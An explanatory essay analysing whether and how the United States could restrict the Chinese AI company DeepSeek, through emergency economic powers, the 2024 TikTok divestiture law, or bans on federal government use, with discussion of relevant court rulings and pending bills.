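# Restricting DeepSeek by Act of Congress instead of emergency powers

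## DeepSeek and the executive powers that could restrict it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that makes large language models, which answer questions, draft text and write computer code. Most Americans first heard of it in January 2025, when its free chatbot topped Apple's American download chart. American officials worry that Chinese law gives the state broad access to the company's data, and that American businesses will become dependent on Chinese models.

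The President can act on those worries under powers that Congress has delegated, chiefly emergency powers over foreign commerce. Congress can also pass a law, as it did in 2024 when it required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. Which route would survive a lawsuit depends a good deal on what the government is trying to restrict, because "DeepSeek" refers to several different things.

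### What a restriction could target

- The DeepSeek app is the chatbot that the company itself runs, on its website and on phones. Whatever a user types goes to servers in China.
- The programming interface lets software developers send requests from their own programs to DeepSeek's servers, for a fee that depends on volume.
- The open-weight models are files of trained parameters, or weights, that DeepSeek publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. An American firm can run them on its own machines or through an American cloud provider, and then no data reaches DeepSeek.
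- Other companies build products on those files. The search company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that Chinese censorship suppresses and released the result under a new name.

There is no official count of the app's American users. The interface appeals to users because of its price. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* gives $0.87 per million tokens (word fragments) of output for DeepSeek's V4-Pro model, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. As for the weights, Microsoft and Amazon have offered DeepSeek models through their cloud services since early 2025, and a November 2026 report by two House committee chairs describes wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models in general. But the best-known corporate users have mostly talked about other Chinese developers. Coinbase's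 chief executive, Brian Armstrong, says the company runs GLM-5.2 and Kimi and has cut its AI spending nearly in half. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. A measure that names only DeepSeek would not restrict the use of these other models.

The main federal restriction on DeepSeek in force at the end of 2026 applies to the government's own computers. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, has barred civilian agencies from buying DeepSeek products and told them to remove any they have, including third-party products built with DeepSeek's models. The department made the order public on October 19, 2026, months after Mullin issued it. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates his letter to June 26, while *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) puts the order in late July. TechCrunch reported that a December 2025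 law had already targeted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

Mullin acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers what the government buys and uses. Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports.

The administration has considered going further by adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. An interagency panel approved the listing, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes such a listing as effectively cutting off American access without a license. Commercial pressure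 may have that effect, but the Entity List legally controls what Americans export to a listed company. Someone who downloads a published file from an American website exports nothing to DeepSeek, so a ban on using the models would need a different power.

### Emergency powers and the Commerce Department's rules

The broadest power that could restrict DeepSeek comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). To use it, the President must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. No court or agency has to agree in advance. The President may then regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, including its import and use. The President usually delegates this work to the Treasury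 Department, which runs sanctions, or to the Commerce Department.

The emergency expires after a year unless the President renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the President can veto the resolution. A willful violation of an IEEPA order can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties require no proof of willfulness and can reach $250,000 (since raised for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger.

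In May 2019 President Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which used IEEPA to declare an emergency over foreign technology in American networks. The Commerce Department carries out the order through its rules on information and communications technology and services, known as the ICTS rules. To restrict a transaction under these rules, the Secretary of Commerce must make two findings. The first is that the technology comes from a company that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over, and the Secretary's list of adversaries includes China. The second is that the transaction poses an undue risk of sabotage to American technology or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or otherwise poses an unacceptable risk to national security or the safety of Americans.

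In outline, Commerce opens a review on its own initiative or after another agency refers a case. The Secretary consults other departments and, if the transaction looks dangerous, issues an initial determination. The companies then have 30 days to contest it or offer safeguards. After consulting again, the Secretary allows the transaction, allows it on conditions, or prohibits it. Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of products, after public notice and comment. Either way, violators face IEEPA's penalties.

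DeepSeek would have trouble disputing the first finding, since it is a Chinese company under Chinese jurisdiction. The risk finding would be easier to support for the app and the interface, where data flows to China, than for weights running on an American server. For those weights, the government would have to rely on something like hidden flaws in the model or the danger of depending on a Chinese supplier. Commerce reportedly drafted supply-chain rules on Chinese open models as early as summer 2025. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports, citing Axios, that advisers who favored lighter regulation blocked the rules.

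### The exceptions for communications and information

IEEPA contains two exceptions that could defeat a DeepSeek ban. The first bars the President from using the statute to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", any personal communication that transfers nothing of value. The second does the same for the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format or medium. Congress added the second exception, known as the Berman amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, compact disks and news wire feeds.

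Both exceptions are written as limits on the President's authority. The Secretary of Commerce applies the ICTS rules using authority that the President delegated under IEEPA. The Secretary presumably cannot have more of that authority than the President had, so the exceptions probably limit the ICTS rules as well.

Members of Congress have drafted bills on that assumption. *Two New Bills on TikTok and Beyond* (Sherman, 2023) describes two, neither of which became law. The RESTRICT Act, from Senators Mark Warner and John Thune, would have given Commerce a separate power to review foreign technology and kept existing ICTS actions in force "without regard to any restriction or limitation" in IEEPA. The DATA Act, from Representative Michael McCaul, would have amended IEEPA itself so that "sensitive personal data" no longer counted as informational material. Sherman doubted that data could be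 separated from information in this way, since a TikTok video in which someone describes an illness is both. The same is true of a question to a chatbot about one's symptoms.

Courts have not decided whether a chatbot's answers are informational materials. The exception for such materials arguably covers answers from the DeepSeek app, because they are text that arrives from abroad and the exception applies regardless of format or medium. But the Treasury's sanctions regulations have long excluded material that is not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. A chatbot composes its answer only after the user asks, so the government could argue that the app is a service and does not supply publications at all. The personal-communications exception seems to fit less well, because only one party to the conversation is a person.

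Weight files are nearly the opposite case. They are finished before anyone downloads them, and DeepSeek publishes them worldwide for free, much as a publisher might give away a reference work. But they consist of billions of numbers that nobody reads and that do something only when a computer runs them, so a court might decide that they are more like a machine part than a film or a newspaper.

Once the file is in the United States, an order forbidding an American cloud company to run a copy on an American server for an American customer may involve no import. That makes the Berman amendment less likely to block the order, but the government would then have to show that DeepSeek still has an "interest" in the copy. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model with almost no conditions. The company presumably keeps whatever copyright it has, but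 it is unclear whether that is a sufficient interest. An order would be even harder to apply to a product that an American firm has heavily retrained.

### The TikTok and WeChat orders of 2020

The nearest precedents come from August 2020, when President Trump invoked IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The Commerce Department then listed the prohibited transactions for each app, which for TikTok included carrying it in an app store and providing it with internet hosting. Three federal courts blocked the restrictions before trial.

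In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, a court in San Francisco relied on the First Amendment. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for WeChat, and the judge found serious questions about whether the ban burdened more speech than the government's security concerns required. She noted narrower options, such as removing the app from government devices.

The courts decided the two TikTok cases on the basis of IEEPA itself. In *Marland v. Trump*, which a group of TikTok users brought in Pennsylvania, the court held that Commerce's list would at least "indirectly regulate the exchange of informational materials". In *TikTok v. Trump*, the company's own suit, a court in Washington, D.C., concluded that the government had "likely exceeded IEEPA's express limitations". The government had framed its measures as limits on business dealings, but both judges considered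 how they would affect what users could send and receive. The Washington court also refused to read a "cyber-espionage exception" into the Berman amendment. That refusal matters for DeepSeek because the main argument against the app is the fear that China will collect Americans' data.

These were preliminary rulings by trial courts, and no appeals court reviewed the IEEPA question on its merits. President Biden rescinded the TikTok order in June 2021, before the injunctions expired, and replaced it with Executive Order 14034, which required the Commerce Department to set up a program for foreign-controlled apps in general. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok* (2025) describes this sequence.

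How far the rulings apply to DeepSeek is uncertain. An order removing its app from American stores would look much like the TikTok order, and DeepSeek or its users would surely cite *Marland*. But TikTok carried videos between people, while DeepSeek's answers come from an AI model that a Chinese company operates. The WeChat ruling would help DeepSeek less, because people who lose one chatbot have many others to choose from.

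### Kaspersky and connected cars

Commerce has since used the ICTS rules to impose outright bans. In June 2024 it prohibited Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates at the end of September, but existing users could keep using the software without penalty. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule against certain Chinese and Russian technology in passenger cars. Its restrictions begin with model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for connectivity hardware.

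Commerce can therefore shut one company out of the market or write rules for an industry. Neither action is much help in interpreting the Berman amendment, because antivirus programs and car modems are hard to describe as publications. The Kaspersky ban also worked partly because antivirus software loses its value without updates, whereas a downloaded model would keep working after Commerce cut off the supply.

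Tom's Hardware lists other obstacles to a ban on weights. Copies sit in public repositories and on file-sharing networks, and a firm can run one in a data center with no internet connection. Companies also modify the models and combine them with their own data until it is hard to tell which parts came from the Chinese model. The app would be easier to restrict. Determined users could reach it through a VPN, which disguises their location, but most people would give up once it disappeared from app stores and stopped taking payments.

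### What *Learning Resources v. Trump* settled

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every trading partner. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

The Court relied mostly on the statute's wording. IEEPA lets the President "regulate" importation, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that this does not ordinarily include the power to tax. "Regulate" appears in a list with eight other verbs, including "block", "nullify", "prevent" and "prohibit", and none of the others is a way of raising money. The government argued that if the President can prohibit imports outright, he can also take the smaller step of imposing a tariff. The Court disagreed because it considered tariffs "different in kind, not degree" from IEEPA's other powers.

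A DeepSeek ban would be a prohibition, and the emergency powers statute includes the word "prohibit". If anything, the Supreme Court's tariff opinion helps the government here, since the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) quotes the Court as accepting that such verbs cover "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". But the tariff case did not involve informational materials. The power to prohibit imports is still subject to the exceptions that Congress wrote into the same section, and those exceptions defeated the TikTok order.

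The justices in the majority also split over method, which leaves some doubt about very broad orders. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for actions of great economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. An order against one chatbot would probably not trigger the doctrine, but a ban on every Chinese open-weight model might, especially if it covered copies that American companies already run on their own servers.

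### Executive action or legislation

The published case for executive action is largely that the government needs a standing process. When Warner introduced the RESTRICT Act in 2023, he said that the government should deal with dangerous technologies "before they gain a foothold in America" and stop playing "Whac-A-Mole" with one product at a time. Thune complained of a "piecemeal approach". Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, endorsed the bill because it would let the executive branch address both single transactions and whole classes of them. Sherman liked the flexibility of letting the Secretary order safeguards where a ban would go too far.

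The ICTS rules already offer some of this. Commerce has the staff, a list of adversaries and a tested procedure, and it could open a review of DeepSeek without waiting for Congress to vote. But the process can be slow. The connected-car rule took most of a year from the first request for public comment to the final text. Warner and Thune asked Congress for a new statute partly because they did not think the existing powers were sound.

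Those who want Congress to decide have made different arguments. McCaul contrasted Democrats who would defer to an executive review of TikTok with members who wanted to "move forward as a Congress". Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed giving the President power to ban apps and called the DATA Act "overly broad". A statute is also harder to undo than an order, because only Congress can repeal it. One President issued the TikTok order, and the next withdrew it ten months later. But a President can still decline to enforce a statute, as Trump did with the TikTok law in January 2025.

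Some people oppose a ban, whether by Act of Congress or emergency powers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, argues that the leading American labs want the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, American or Chinese, pass safety tests before it reaches the market.

The administration has not settled on a position. In July 2026 it defended open-weight models while accusing Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, of copying an American model's capabilities, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible for companies guilty of such copying. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes another idea, an executive order that would let American companies host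 Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

By November, the Treasury and the White House science office had considered a milder measure that would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters story published in The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Airbnb, which would have to disclose its use, replied that it uses only a few Chinese models and runs them through American providers that keep its data separate.

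Congress has little time left to act before the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, even if a committee has approved it or one chamber has passed it, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to reintroduce it in the next Congress. The RESTRICT Act and the DATA Act both lapsed this way in January 2025. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and Senator Josh Hawley's bill to cut AI ties with China, both from 2025, will also lapse unless Congress enacts them on their own or as part of a larger measure such as the yearly defense law.

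## The 2024 TikTok law and whether it covers DeepSeek

The 2024 law aimed at TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, is the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA). It also lets the President apply the same requirement to other apps. It is unclear whether he could apply it to DeepSeek, because the law covers only apps on which users can see what other users have made, and a chatbot mostly shows people answers to their own questions.

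President Biden signed PAFACA on April 24, 2024. It is division H of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 118-50* (2024), a package that includes aid to Ukraine, Israel and the Indo-Pacific. Its text appears in the notes to a companion measure on data brokers, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on transfer of personally identifiable sensitive data of United States individuals* (2024).

### What the law forbids

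PAFACA cuts off the services that an app depends on. App stores and other marketplaces may not distribute or update a "foreign adversary controlled application" for users in the United States. Hosting companies may not supply the storage and computing that keep it running for those users. The Attorney General cannot enforce the law against individual users. The app owner's only direct duty is to give American users their account data on request before the ban begins.

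A store or hosting company that breaks the ban faces a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each American user who accessed, maintained or updated the app as a result. For example, if an app store kept carrying a banned app and 200,000 Americans downloaded it there, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion. People who got the app elsewhere would not count toward that store's total. An owner that withholds account data faces a penalty of up to $500 per affected user.

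The ban starts 270 days after an app comes under the law. The President can extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, if he certifies to Congress that a sale is in progress and that binding agreements are in place. A "qualified divestiture" lifts the ban even if the sale comes after the deadline. For a sale to qualify, the President must find that it ends the foreign adversary's control and rules out any operational relationship between the American business and its former owner, including cooperation on a recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data.

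Anyone challenging PAFACA or a presidential decision under it must sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. A challenge to the law itself is due within 165 days of enactment, and a challenge to a presidential decision is due within 90 days of that decision. TikTok and WeChat users chose local trial courts for their 2020 lawsuits, but DeepSeek's users could not do so under this law.

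### How an app comes under the law

Congress named ByteDance and TikTok in the law. It covers any other operator only if that operator is a "covered company" that a foreign adversary controls and the President determines that it presents a significant threat to national security. The President must first publish a notice of the proposed determination. At least 30 days before making the determination, he must also send Congress a public report, with a classified annex, that describes the specific concern and the assets the owner would have to sell.

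President Biden delegated these powers to the Attorney General in July 2024, and President Trump revoked the delegation in September 2025. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, decided in December 2024, the D.C. Circuit noted that no President had yet begun the process against any company, and it declined to rule on that part of the law for that reason.

DeepSeek plainly meets the test of foreign control. China is one of four listed adversaries, along with Russia, Iran and North Korea, and a company with its headquarters there qualifies automatically. To be a covered company, DeepSeek must also operate a website or app that meets all of these conditions:

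- A user can create an account or profile "to generate, share, and view" text, images, video or similar content.
- The app had more than one million monthly active users in at least two of the three months before the President's determination.
- At least one user can generate or distribute content that other users can view.
- At least one user can view content that other users generated.

DeepSeek almost certainly has enough users to meet the law's one-million-user threshold. The threshold has no stated location requirement, while the penalty clause counts only users "within the land or maritime borders of the United States". That difference suggests that users anywhere in the world count toward the million, so the lack of an official American count may not matter.

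### Whether users can view each other's content

The argument against coverage is that Congress was describing social media. Three of the four conditions involve people sharing content or viewing what others share, which would be an odd way to describe a private exchange with a computer program. pamannai, who is not a lawyer, calls this reading obvious in the newsletter essay *Can Deepseek Be Banned in the U.S* and concludes that DeepSeek falls outside the definition because its users cannot show each other content.

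That last claim is no longer correct, and may never have been. DeepSeek has a share button that creates a web link to a conversation and warns that "anyone with the link can view" it. Cybernews (2026) reported in July that Google had indexed many shared conversations, so strangers could find them by searching. Peec AI (2026), a company that studies AI search, found that 20% of a small set of these links were in English.

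On a literal reading, DeepSeek's share button may be enough to meet the law's conditions on sharing content. One account holder can share a conversation and another can open it on DeepSeek's website, and the law requires only "1 or more users" to do each. Sharing does not have to be the app's main purpose. Congress used a primary-purpose test elsewhere in the definition, to exclude apps that exist mainly for product, business or travel reviews, so it presumably left the test out of these conditions deliberately.

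DeepSeek could dispute this. Users write the questions in a shared conversation, but the model writes most of the text, and that text is arguably not content that "other users" generated. Someone who follows a link from Google might count as a visitor to the website rather than a user. DeepSeek could also remove the share button, but it is uncertain whether a late change would help, because the law specifies the months in which to count users but no date for judging an app's features.

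The literal reading would cover a great deal of ordinary software, since many office programs can share a link. That breadth matters less because the President could designate only companies that are under foreign adversary control and that he found to be a significant threat. The government has an arguable case, but a nationwide ban that depended on a share button would be vulnerable in court. Judges defer to the President about national security threats, but they would decide for themselves what "covered company" means.

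The Justice Department's public summary of the law, *Foreign Adversary Apps* (2025), is broader than the statute but cannot extend it. The summary describes a power to designate any website or application "that meets certain criteria" without listing the criteria, and it does not mention chatbots.

In The Volokh Conspiracy's *If Biden Knocked Tiktok, Can Trump Deep-Six DeepSeek?* (January 2025), law professor Josh Blackman argued that the government would have a stronger case against DeepSeek than it had against TikTok. He pointed out that people ask AI apps about everything, including confidential business matters. He also thought the free speech claim was weaker, because TikTok's creators used the app to make videos and DeepSeek's users have no similar expressive interest. These arguments concern whether a ban would be constitutional, so they help the government only if it has a statute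 that applies to DeepSeek. Blackman did not discuss the definition of a covered company.

### Naming DeepSeek in the statute

Congress could avoid the problem by adding DeepSeek to the clause that names ByteDance and TikTok. The government would then not need to prove that DeepSeek is a covered company, and the President would not have to make a finding, publish a notice or report to Congress.

However, adding a single line to name DeepSeek would create a timing problem. For companies named in the text, the 270 days run from PAFACA's enactment in April 2024 and ended on January 19, 2025. Read literally, the amended law would ban DeepSeek as soon as the amendment took effect. The 165-day deadline for challenging the statute passed in October 2024, before most Americans had heard of the company. Courts probably wouldn't bar a lawsuit by DeepSeek on that basis, but a careful drafter would reset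 both dates.

In a May 2025 interview with Axios, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, called DeepSeek's situation "very similar" to TikTok's. He said the main difference was that ByteDance had always maintained that a firewall protected American data, while DeepSeek openly acknowledges storing it in China. Asked whether he planned a bill to ban DeepSeek, Moolenaar replied that his focus was on enforcing the TikTok law. He expected the TikTok deal and the court rulings to guide "future legislation that would cover DeepSeek and other apps", which suggests he did not think PAFACA already settled the matter. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026) likewise leaves it to Congress to consider whether to act on other Chinese platforms.

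### What a ban would miss

Even a clearly lawful designation would leave much of DeepSeek available. American app stores would remove the app and stop updating existing copies. But PAFACA applies only to services that app stores and hosting companies carry out inside the United States, and it does not require internet providers to block anything. If DeepSeek ran its website entirely from servers in China, Americans could probably still open it in a browser.

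DeepSeek's programming interface would also be hard to restrict. An American company that builds an app on it operates that app itself, so stores could keep carrying the app even though users' questions go to DeepSeek's servers. The government might argue that DeepSeek "indirectly" operates the app because its model answers those questions. But the statute's examples of indirect operation are through a parent company, subsidiary or affiliate, and an ordinary customer is none of these.

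The law's terms fit the open-weight models even less well. Someone who has downloaded the weights no longer needs an app store or a hosting company. When an American cloud provider runs a copy for its customers, the operator is a company that no foreign adversary controls.

The government could argue that the law bars public websites from offering DeepSeek's weights for download. The ban on marketplaces covers a designated application "including any source code of such application", and the law defines source code unusually broadly, as the "viewable and nonviewable" content of a software application, including its "functional content". Under this argument, the weights are the functional content of the DeepSeek app, and a website that offers them for download is a marketplace.

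The argument that the law's reference to source code covers DeepSeek's published weights is strongest where the app runs those same weights. Even then, the source code has to belong to the designated application, and the marketplace has to be one through which users can access, maintain or update that application. A site that offers only weights does not give anyone the DeepSeek app. The clause on hosting companies does not mention source code, so the reference would not stop an American provider from running its own copy. At most, it gives the government an argument against some download sites.

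### The TikTok rulings

ByteDance, TikTok and several groups of users challenged the law in 2024, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against them on December 6. The court assumed that the First Amendment required strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work about as well. It found that the law met this test on two separate grounds: China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans, and it could covertly manipulate what they saw.

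The judges called their conclusion "fact-bound" and gave weight to the government's years of work on the problem. TikTok counted at least 14 meetings or calls about a possible security agreement. Officials rejected the final proposal because some American data would still have gone to China and because they doubted they could monitor compliance.

TikTok also argued that the law was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without trial, which the Constitution forbids. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the law singled out TikTok but held that it was not a punishment. The court compared it to ordinary limits on the lines of business a company may enter, relying partly on its earlier ruling about Kaspersky's software. It also found that TikTok could return to the market at any time by completing a sale, that the law served a purpose other than punishment, and that there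 was no clear evidence Congress had meant to punish. The court did not decide whether the ban on bills of attainder protects corporations.

The Supreme Court affirmed on narrower grounds, with no dissents, in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on January 17, 2025. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. They chose that test because the government's concern about data had nothing to do with what people said on TikTok.

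The opinion relies on the amount of data involved. TikTok had 170 million American users and could collect, among other things, the contact lists of people who allowed it access. The government feared that China could use this data to track federal employees or prepare blackmail. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to do so. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction because it was a reasonable inference from China's long record of gathering data on Americans. They also stressed that a sale would end the ban.

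The justices found that Congress would have passed the law because of data collection alone, so they did not rely on the fear of manipulated content. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, thought the Court was right to leave the manipulation argument aside: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The majority emphasized the "inherent narrowness" of its holding and wrote that a law aimed at any other speaker would need "a distinct inquiry".

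### Applying the rulings to a chatbot

The reasoning about data applies readily to the DeepSeek app. TikTok disputed how much information reached China, whereas DeepSeek says in its privacy policy that it stores users' data there. People can reveal more by what they type into a chatbot than by what they watch. The government would still have to show the scale of the problem without a figure like TikTok's 170 million US users, and a law passed quickly would lack the years of negotiation that preceded the TikTok law.

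DeepSeek itself would have a weaker speech claim than TikTok, which operates in the United States through a California company. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated in a footnote that foreign organizations have no First Amendment rights in what they do abroad. American users have a right to receive information, but DeepSeek's users would not lose an audience as TikTok's creators would.

A ban would be harder to defend if Congress justified it by DeepSeek's answers, which often follow the Chinese government's line. That justification depends on content, and the U.S. Supreme Court avoided endorsing a similar one. The Court's reasoning about data also doesn't support banning weights that run on American servers, because those servers send no data to China.

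Wang and Lee (2026), in *The Exception That Persists*, warn against extending the TikTok decision to situations without the same exceptional risks. Like Sherman, they doubt that the government can neatly separate sensitive data from speech, and a ban on a chatbot would face the same difficulty.

### The suspended ban and the joint venture

PAFACA's ban on TikTok took effect on January 19, 2025, and Apple and Google removed the app from their stores. President Trump took office the next day and told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. The stores restored TikTok in February. The statute allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and required certifications to Congress. The House Republican Policy Committee counted four extensions by the time Trump issued a further order in September 2025.

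The companies that carried TikTok relied on the President's word that they would not face enormous penalties. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, warned that he could suddenly reverse himself if TikTok did something he disliked. That uncertainty gave the President more influence over TikTok than Congress had written into the law.

Wang and Lee recount that Trump approved the outline of a deal in September 2025 and TikTok completed it in January 2026. American investors and others now hold most of a new joint venture that runs the American app. The Congressional Research Service puts ByteDance's share at up to 20%. Under PAFACA, a Chinese stake of 20% or more counts as foreign adversary control, but Lawfare reported that ByteDance's stake was said to be below that limit.

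According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, the reported terms would let the venture license ByteDance's algorithm and retrain it on American data. PAFACA prohibits "any cooperation" with the former owner on running a recommendation algorithm. Whether a license counts as cooperation is debatable, but the law leaves that decision to the President.

The courts upheld the statute, but the government did not enforce it for a year, although it provides that the Attorney General "shall pursue enforcement" after finding a violation. The law did keep pressure on ByteDance, which gave up majority control of its American business after the emergency orders of 2020 had failed to force a sale. The same pressure might achieve less against DeepSeek, which gives away its models and has less of an American business to sell. If Congress relied on the existing designation process, the President would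 have to choose both to start the case and to enforce the ban. If Congress named DeepSeek in the law, the President would not need to start a case but would still have to choose to enforce the ban.

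## The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act and other federal-use bans

A ban on government use is a much smaller step than the TikTok law, and Congress has already enacted part of one. The defense law for fiscal 2026 removes DeepSeek's AI from Pentagon systems and its app from the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The bill that began this effort, the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, would cover the whole executive branch but has not become law.

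### What H.R. 1121 requires

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), H.R. 1121, in the U.S. House on February 7, 2025, with 16 other members from both parties. The bill has only one operative section.

That section applies to "the DeepSeek application" and to any successor application or service developed or provided by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or by a company it owns. Naming the fund makes it harder to evade the ban by renaming the chatbot. But a successor from a company that High-Flyer finances but does not own would not be covered.

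The bill covers executive agencies, which include the Cabinet departments, the armed services, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations. It does not cover Congress or the federal courts. The bill uses an existing definition of information technology, which includes equipment an agency uses and some equipment a contractor uses on the agency's behalf. A civil servant could still use DeepSeek at home on a personal phone.

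The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the White House, would have 60 days after enactment to write standards requiring agencies to remove the software. It would have to consult the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence, the General Services Administration and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The bill gives agencies no deadline for finishing the removal, so OMB would have to set one.

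OMB's standards must include exceptions for law enforcement, national security activities and security researchers. An agency that relies on an exception must document what it does to reduce the risk.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover DeepSeek's open-weight models. If Microsoft ran one in its own cloud for an agency, Microsoft would be providing the service, and a file of weights is not obviously an "application". The government could argue that the bill also covers services that High-Flyer's companies "developed". The sponsors seem to have been thinking mainly about the app, but OMB could take a position on open-weight models in its standards.

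### The TikTok device ban

The sponsors copied the structure of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which gave OMB the same 60 days and the same officials to consult. That act named TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, while the new bill names DeepSeek and High-Flyer. Senator Josh Hawley first introduced the TikTok measure in March 2020, and President Biden signed it on December 29, 2022, as part of a large spending law. Hawley soon pressed OMB to move faster, according to his office's *Hawley Demands OMB Expedite Implementation of TikTok Ban on Government Devices* (2023).

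On February 27, the day OMB's guidance was due, its director, Shalanda Young (2023), told agencies in *"No TikTok on Government Devices" Implementation Guidance* to remove the app within 30 days and to block traffic between their systems and TikTok. Contracting officials then extended the ban to private companies. The federal contracting rule *4.2202 Prohibition* covers technology that a contractor uses under a federal contract, including equipment its employees provide, so an engineer who does contract work on a personal phone cannot keep TikTok on it.

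A DeepSeek law could likewise extend to federal contractors. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) warned that regulators could apply a ban to all of them, possibly including those that sell ordinary commercial products or hold very small contracts.

### The evidence and the bill's progress

The sponsors relied on a finding that Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company, published that same week. Feroot found that the login page of DeepSeek's website contained heavily disguised code with links to computer systems belonging to China Mobile, a Chinese state-owned telecommunications company. In 2019, American regulators refused China Mobile permission to operate in the United States. Outside experts who examined the page for the Associated Press confirmed that the code was there.

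Neither Feroot nor the outside experts saw data go to China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, although they could not rule it out for other users. Gottheimer went further, saying there was "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek to steal Americans' data, and he called the company "a five-alarm national security fire". ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices* published a statement in which LaHood said the bill would close "backdoor operations". Feroot had found a possible route for data, which is a good reason to keep the app off an official's phone but does not prove theft. Code on a login page also provides no information about weights that an agency runs on its own machines.

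Senators Jacky Rosen, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts introduced a companion bill, S. 765, on February 27, 2025. The U.S. Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025) matches the House text almost word for word and went to the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In July 2026, PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, still listed the House bill, H.R. 1121, in the House Oversight Committee.

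### From one app to a class of models

Later bills would cover more people and restrict more AI systems. In May 2025 Rosen joined Senator Bill Cassidy in introducing S. 1638, the U.S. Senate's *Protection Against Foreign Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025* (2025), which would bar federal contractors from using DeepSeek for any work on a federal contract. Whether H.R. 1121 applies depends on whose equipment is used, but S. 1638 would prohibit a consultant from drafting an agency's report with DeepSeek even on a private laptop. The consultant could still use DeepSeek for a private client.

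The Secretary of Commerce could waive S. 1638's ban for research or for a national security objective, after consulting the Secretary of Defense. The bill specifies no penalty, so agencies would presumably rely on the usual remedies for breach of contract. The ban covers only DeepSeek and High-Flyer, but the bill also requires a report within a year on AI platforms from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The report would have to cover censorship, propaganda, evasion of American chip controls and foreign governments' access to users' data.

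The No Adversarial AI Act, from June 2025, names no company. Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters sponsored the Senate version, S. 2177, and Representative John Moolenaar sponsored H.R. 4142 in the House. The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) would work as follows:

- Within 60 days, the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that studies supply-chain risks, lists AI that a foreign adversary has produced or developed.
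- Within 90 days, agencies review the listed AI and consider removing it.
- Within 180 days, OMB publishes the list. The council must update it at least every 180 days.
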